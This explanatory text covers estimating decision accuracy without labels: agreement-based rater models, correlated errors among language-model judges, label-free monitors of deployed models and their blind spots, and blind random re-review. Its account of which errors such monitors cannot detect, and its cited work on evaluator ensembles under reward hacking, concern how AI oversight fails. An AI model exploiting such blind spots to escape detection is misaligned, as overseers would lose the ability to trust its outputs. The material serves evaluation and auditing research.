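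An institution can preserve more of the differences between its officials by first giving the model to a randomly chosen half of them. Access to the model then serves as an instrument, as long as the institution still assigns cases at random and access changes the decisions. The comparison lasts only until every official has the model, and analysts can use it later only if the institution records who decided each case and which score, if any, that official saw.

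## What agreement and label-free alarms can show

Comparing officials reveals little once they all follow the same model, and many decisions have no later outcome to check. A simple alternative is to collect several answers to each case, from people or models, and treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more careful version, which uses only the raters' answers to estimate how often each rater is right.

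### Three raters and no right answers

The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible answer. A simpler version, with three raters and yes-or-no cases, shows how it works. It assumes that each rater is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, that the raters err independently, and that all do better than chance.

A rater's *skill* is 2 × accuracy − 1, so a coin toss has a skill of 0 and a perfect rater has a skill of 1. The *agreement score* of two raters is 2 × the share of cases on which they agree, minus 1. Raters with accuracies *p* and *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of cases. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so the agreement score is the product of the two skills.

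Suppose three raters have true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 85%, but nobody knows these figures. Their skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, a score of 0.48. Raters 1 and 3 agree on 78% (0.56), and raters 2 and 3 on 71% (0.42). To find rater 1's skill, an analyst multiplies the two scores that involve rater 1 and divides by the third. The result, 0.48 × 0.56 / 0.42 = 0.64, is the square of the skill, so the skill is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies.

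Now suppose raters 1 and 2 tend to make the same mistakes. They are wrong together on 8% of cases instead of 2%, so they agree on 86% of cases and their score rises from 0.48 to 0.72. Nobody's accuracy has changed, but the estimates have:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 87% |
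| 3 | 85% | 85% | 79% |

Rater 3 is better than rater 2 but now looks worst, because the method treats disagreement with raters 1 and 2 as error. If rater 1 is a model and rater 2 is a reviewer who often defers to it, an institution that trusted these estimates would discount rater 3, its only independent judge.

With only three raters, the analyst can't detect this, because three skill values can fit the three pairwise scores exactly. A fourth rater allows a check: if all errors are independent, the score for raters 1 and 2 times the score for raters 3 and 4 should equal the score for raters 1 and 3 times the score for raters 2 and 4. If the fourth rater is independent and right 75% of the time, the products are 0.252 and 0.168, so the analyst would know that something was wrong.

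Even that check misses an error that all the raters share. Suppose they all misread a rule in the same way, the misreading gives the wrong answer on 10% of cases, and the raters differ only in how carefully they apply it. The method then measures accuracy against the misread rule, so its estimate for rater 1 is still 90%, although rater 1 is right on only 82% of cases. It cannot detect the error because, as before, the raters' answers would look the same if the misreading were correct.

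Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result for judges who give numerical scores. If three judges score an answer 8, 8 and 9, its true quality might be 8, with one judge slightly generous, or 5, with all three far too generous. Across a set of answers, any pattern in the judges' shared error could instead be a pattern in true quality, and the scores would be the same. An analyst therefore cannot identify a shared error from the scores without an outside reference or a further assumption.

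### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so their errors can't be assumed to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. This overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

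Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation)

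Nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy.

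Adding similar evaluators can create false confidence. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that if twelve evaluators' biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their judgements reduces bias about as much as using 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging still cuts random error to 29% of one evaluator's, so the panel's average is much steadier than a single evaluator's judgement but almost as biased.

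In the three-rater example, the errors of raters 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5. At Kohli's average of 0.39, the estimates would still be about 97%, 85% and 80%, with the independent rater lowest. Kohli also tested whether Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of combining votes could raise the panel's accuracy to that of independent voters. Even with access to the reference answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap.

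Models also share errors on legal questions, which are closer to institutional decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but no one could tell from the votes which model that was. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the same pattern in forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

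Even a complete table of pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from none of the questions to a quarter of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The count is small, and some of the 17 could be errors in the answer key. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models missed the same 12.7%.

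Choosing a checker from a different company sounds like an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open models by measuring how often two models both accepted a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, that share is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

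In one set of tests, which used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it did not fall at all when the activity was read another way. The formula explains why. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the same drop in correlation lowers the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate instead, at the original correlation, would lower them to 4.2%.

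A single model's agreement with itself is no safer as evidence that its answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models do much better on such questions, so this figure is a poor guide to their accuracy. Agreement did predict correctness to some extent in every setting Ding tested, so it can help reviewers decide which answers to check first, but it doesn't justify leaving the others unchecked.

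### Alarms that need no labels

Monitoring software often checks a deployed model for signs of trouble without comparing its outputs to correct answers. To be useful here, its alarms must respond to a stable, self-confirming error, such as when a moderation model keeps overlooking an exemption because it learned to do so from its moderators.

D3M, a method from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, looks for cases on which a model could easily have learned a different answer. It has three stages:

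1. Developers train the model so that its last layer represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. Drawing from this range produces many slightly different versions of the model.
2. On cases like those in the training data, software measures how often each version disagrees with the main model and records the highest rate. It repeats this on many random batches to learn what is normal.
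3. After deployment, it makes the same measurement on new cases. An alarm sounds if the highest rate is above, for example, 90% of the normal values.

The method detected harmful changes in batches of 50 cases 69% of the time for heart-disease records from different hospitals, 74% for everyday photographs and 99% for tissue slides. With batches of ten, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. In a test on hospital records, the alarm went off when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was given older patients and became less accurate. The alarm rarely went off over several years in which the model's performance barely changed.

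D3M would not detect the overlooked exemption. All the versions learned from the same labels, so they would all overlook it, and the normal rate of disagreement already includes such cases. If the platform retrained the model on its own decisions and repeated the second stage, the new baseline would include the error too.

Lenders and fraud teams often use simpler monitors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven kinds, each of which misses some failures. Monitors that track the model's scores miss errors that leave the scores stable, and monitors that track its confidence miss confident wrong answers. Comparing several models fails if they all deteriorate in the same way, and labels from an auxiliary model become unreliable if that model drifts too.

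Solozobov tested four monitors on 1.37 million LendingClub loans, using a model trained on loans from 2008. The monitors tracked changes in applicants' details, the model's scores, and two measures of its certainty. Their readings changed when Solozobov added noise to applicants' details, but did not change at all when he left the details alone and reversed up to 25% of the repayment outcomes. The monitors calculate everything from applicants' details and the model's predictions, so reversing outcomes could not affect the readings, and better software cannot remove this logical limit.

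The monitors also responded to changes unrelated to the injected faults. On the unaltered data, all four were in alarm from 2012 onward because borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. A lender could have learned from the alarms that its applicants were different, but not whether its decisions were worse. Solozobov recommends regular audits with real labels to catch the errors the monitors miss.

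Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a small number of true labels. An auxiliary model labels a large batch of cases, and the true labels are used to correct its bias. Suppose the auxiliary labels imply that the deployed model is wrong on 4% of 10,000 cases. On another 200 cases with true labels, the deployed model is wrong on 11%, but the auxiliary labels imply 5%. The auxiliary labels therefore understate the error rate by about 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 10%. Such estimates are right on average, however poor the auxiliary model is.

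This method could measure the errors caused by the overlooked exemption if the people supplying the true labels knew about it, but the alarm would not go off. It goes off only when the average error rate since deployment clearly exceeds the starting rate by more than a chosen tolerance. A model that starts with a 10% error rate and stays there never triggers it. Averaging also delays the alarm. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after 20 months, the average takes another five months to rise by two percentage points.

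| Monitor | New kinds of cases arrive | Error present from the start | Right answers change but cases look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | Alarm if the versions disagree more | No alarm | No alarm |
| Solozobov's four monitors | Alarm, even if harmless | No alarm | No alarm |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Alarm if errors rise enough | No alarm | Alarm if errors rise enough and the added labels are right |

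An institution could fix part of this by comparing the corrected estimate with an absolute limit, such as 5%, instead of with the starting rate. The comparison would then depend entirely on the quality of the true labels. If those labels came from staff who had seen the model's answers, the correction would shrink toward zero.

### Asking the same question in another form

Agreement between answers is more informative when the questions are designed to expose mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

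Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the contradictions prove an error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, both reject the true claim, which looks the same as a correct answer without labels. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove between 2% and 11%. A moderation model that overlooks an exemption would accept that a post breaks the rule and reject that the rule allows it, so this error would never produce a contradiction.

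Another approach keeps the content and changes its presentation. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) built a program that charts the same data in eight styles, varying features such as colors, fonts and plotting software. The right answer to each question about the data is the same in every style, so any disagreement between the eight answers comes from the model.

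Across three models, taking the majority answer across chart styles raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points over a single chart. Asking eight times about the same chart helped much less. Agreement across styles also predicted correctness well, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91. However, the styles must actually differ. In an earlier version of the experiment, a software fault drew every chart with the same plotting library, the feature that mattered most, and one of the main comparisons was reversed.

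Khanbayov and Kurban also prove when high agreement guarantees a correct majority, which depends on how widely the model's wrong answers are spread. Long-run agreement above one-third is enough if no single wrong answer ever accounts for more than a third of the wrong responses, but no level of agreement is enough if all the wrong responses are identical. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so by this theorem agreement can never guarantee that the majority is correct. Measuring the spread of wrong answers also requires knowing the correct answers.

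The researchers then fine-tuned one model on its own majority answers for 250 charts, without using the correct answers, and repeated this five times. On types of chart left out of the training, agreement rose in every run, while the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 points. On scatter plots, where the original majority was often wrong, the model gave its wrong answers more consistently after training. This drift toward self-consistency resembles the collapses seen in majority-vote training. The experiment covers only one model and artificial charts. Kaya and colleagues had reported gains from a related method on natural images, so the result depends on the setting.

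### Blind re-decision of a random sample

A blind second review of randomly chosen cases can show whether labels follow the model. It can also bring an institution closer to the ground truth on matters of judgement. The sample should come from all the institution's decisions, including automated ones and those nobody appealed. Reviewers need each file as it stood on the day of the decision, with anything that could bias them removed, even the name of a "high-risk" queue. They record their answer and the rule it rests on before seeing the original decision.

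The sample size depends on what the institution wants to find. If reviewers would disagree with 10% of all decisions, a sample of 400 will usually estimate that rate to within three percentage points, and a sample of 1,600 to within one and a half. Detecting errors confined to one type of case takes a larger sample. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a type that makes up 1% of decisions, but a single disagreement would look like an isolated mistake. To collect 30 such cases, the institution would need to sample about 3,000 decisions at random or select that type more often.

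An institution can safely sample some types of case more often than others if it knows each case's chance of selection. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random audits with known probabilities for AI systems judged by other models. The Horvitz–Thompson weighting that can correct patrol records also works here. Suppose an office samples 200 of 1,000 applications from one group and 200 of the other 19,000. Reviewers disagree with 40 decisions in the first sample and ten in the second. Each sampled case stands for five applications in the first group and 95 in the second, so the estimate is 200 + 950 = 1,150 disputed decisions, or 5.75% of the total. The unweighted share across the two samples is 12.5%, more than twice as high.

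Comparisons between groups also need enough cases in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 15%, an auditor needs about 140 cases per group. For rates of 5% and 10%, the auditor needs about 430. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for groups too small for the data to reveal existing unfairness. Finding no significant difference in such a group should not reassure anyone. An office that tests every month also risks false alarms. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the office has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, so it needs a test designed for repeated use.

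Reviewers also need a standard to judge decisions against. Colleagues who follow the usual guidance can show whether a decision matched normal practice, while the people who wrote the policy, or outside lawyers, can show whether normal practice matches the policy. An institution worried that it has long misread its policy needs the second comparison. It should also specify which version of the policy applies, since judging old decisions by a later version could make correct ones look wrong.

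Even experts with the same instructions can differ in strictness. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found large differences in experts' average scores, which suggests that the same score meant different things to different experts. Asking specific yes-or-no questions and giving every reviewer a random mix of cases both reduce this problem. Without the random mix, a strict reviewer assigned to one group would make that group's original decisions look too lenient.

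Reviewers make random mistakes too, which distort a simple count of disagreements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overstate the accuracy of a poor system and understate that of a good one. Having two reviewers independently re-decide each case can correct for this. Suppose the reviewers disagree on 9.5% of cases, and each disagrees with the institution on 14%. The agreement scores are 0.81, 0.72 and 0.72, and the three-rater formula puts each reviewer's accuracy at 95% and the institution's at 90%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is more plausible here than for a model and the staff who use it, because nobody saw anyone else's answer.

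It can still fail if both reviewers learned the same misreading as the institution. If that misreading gives the wrong answer on 5% of cases, all the figures above stay the same, but the institution is right on only 86% of cases. Kohli found that human annotators' errors overlap too, though less than those of models. Reviewers who have worked with a model for years may also have picked up its tendencies, so hiding today's score does not make them independent of the model. Recruiting some reviewers from outside the institution reduces both risks.

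A reviewer who re-decides a case also sees only what is in the file, and so may count a sound refusal as an error if the officer never wrote down what the applicant said at the counter.
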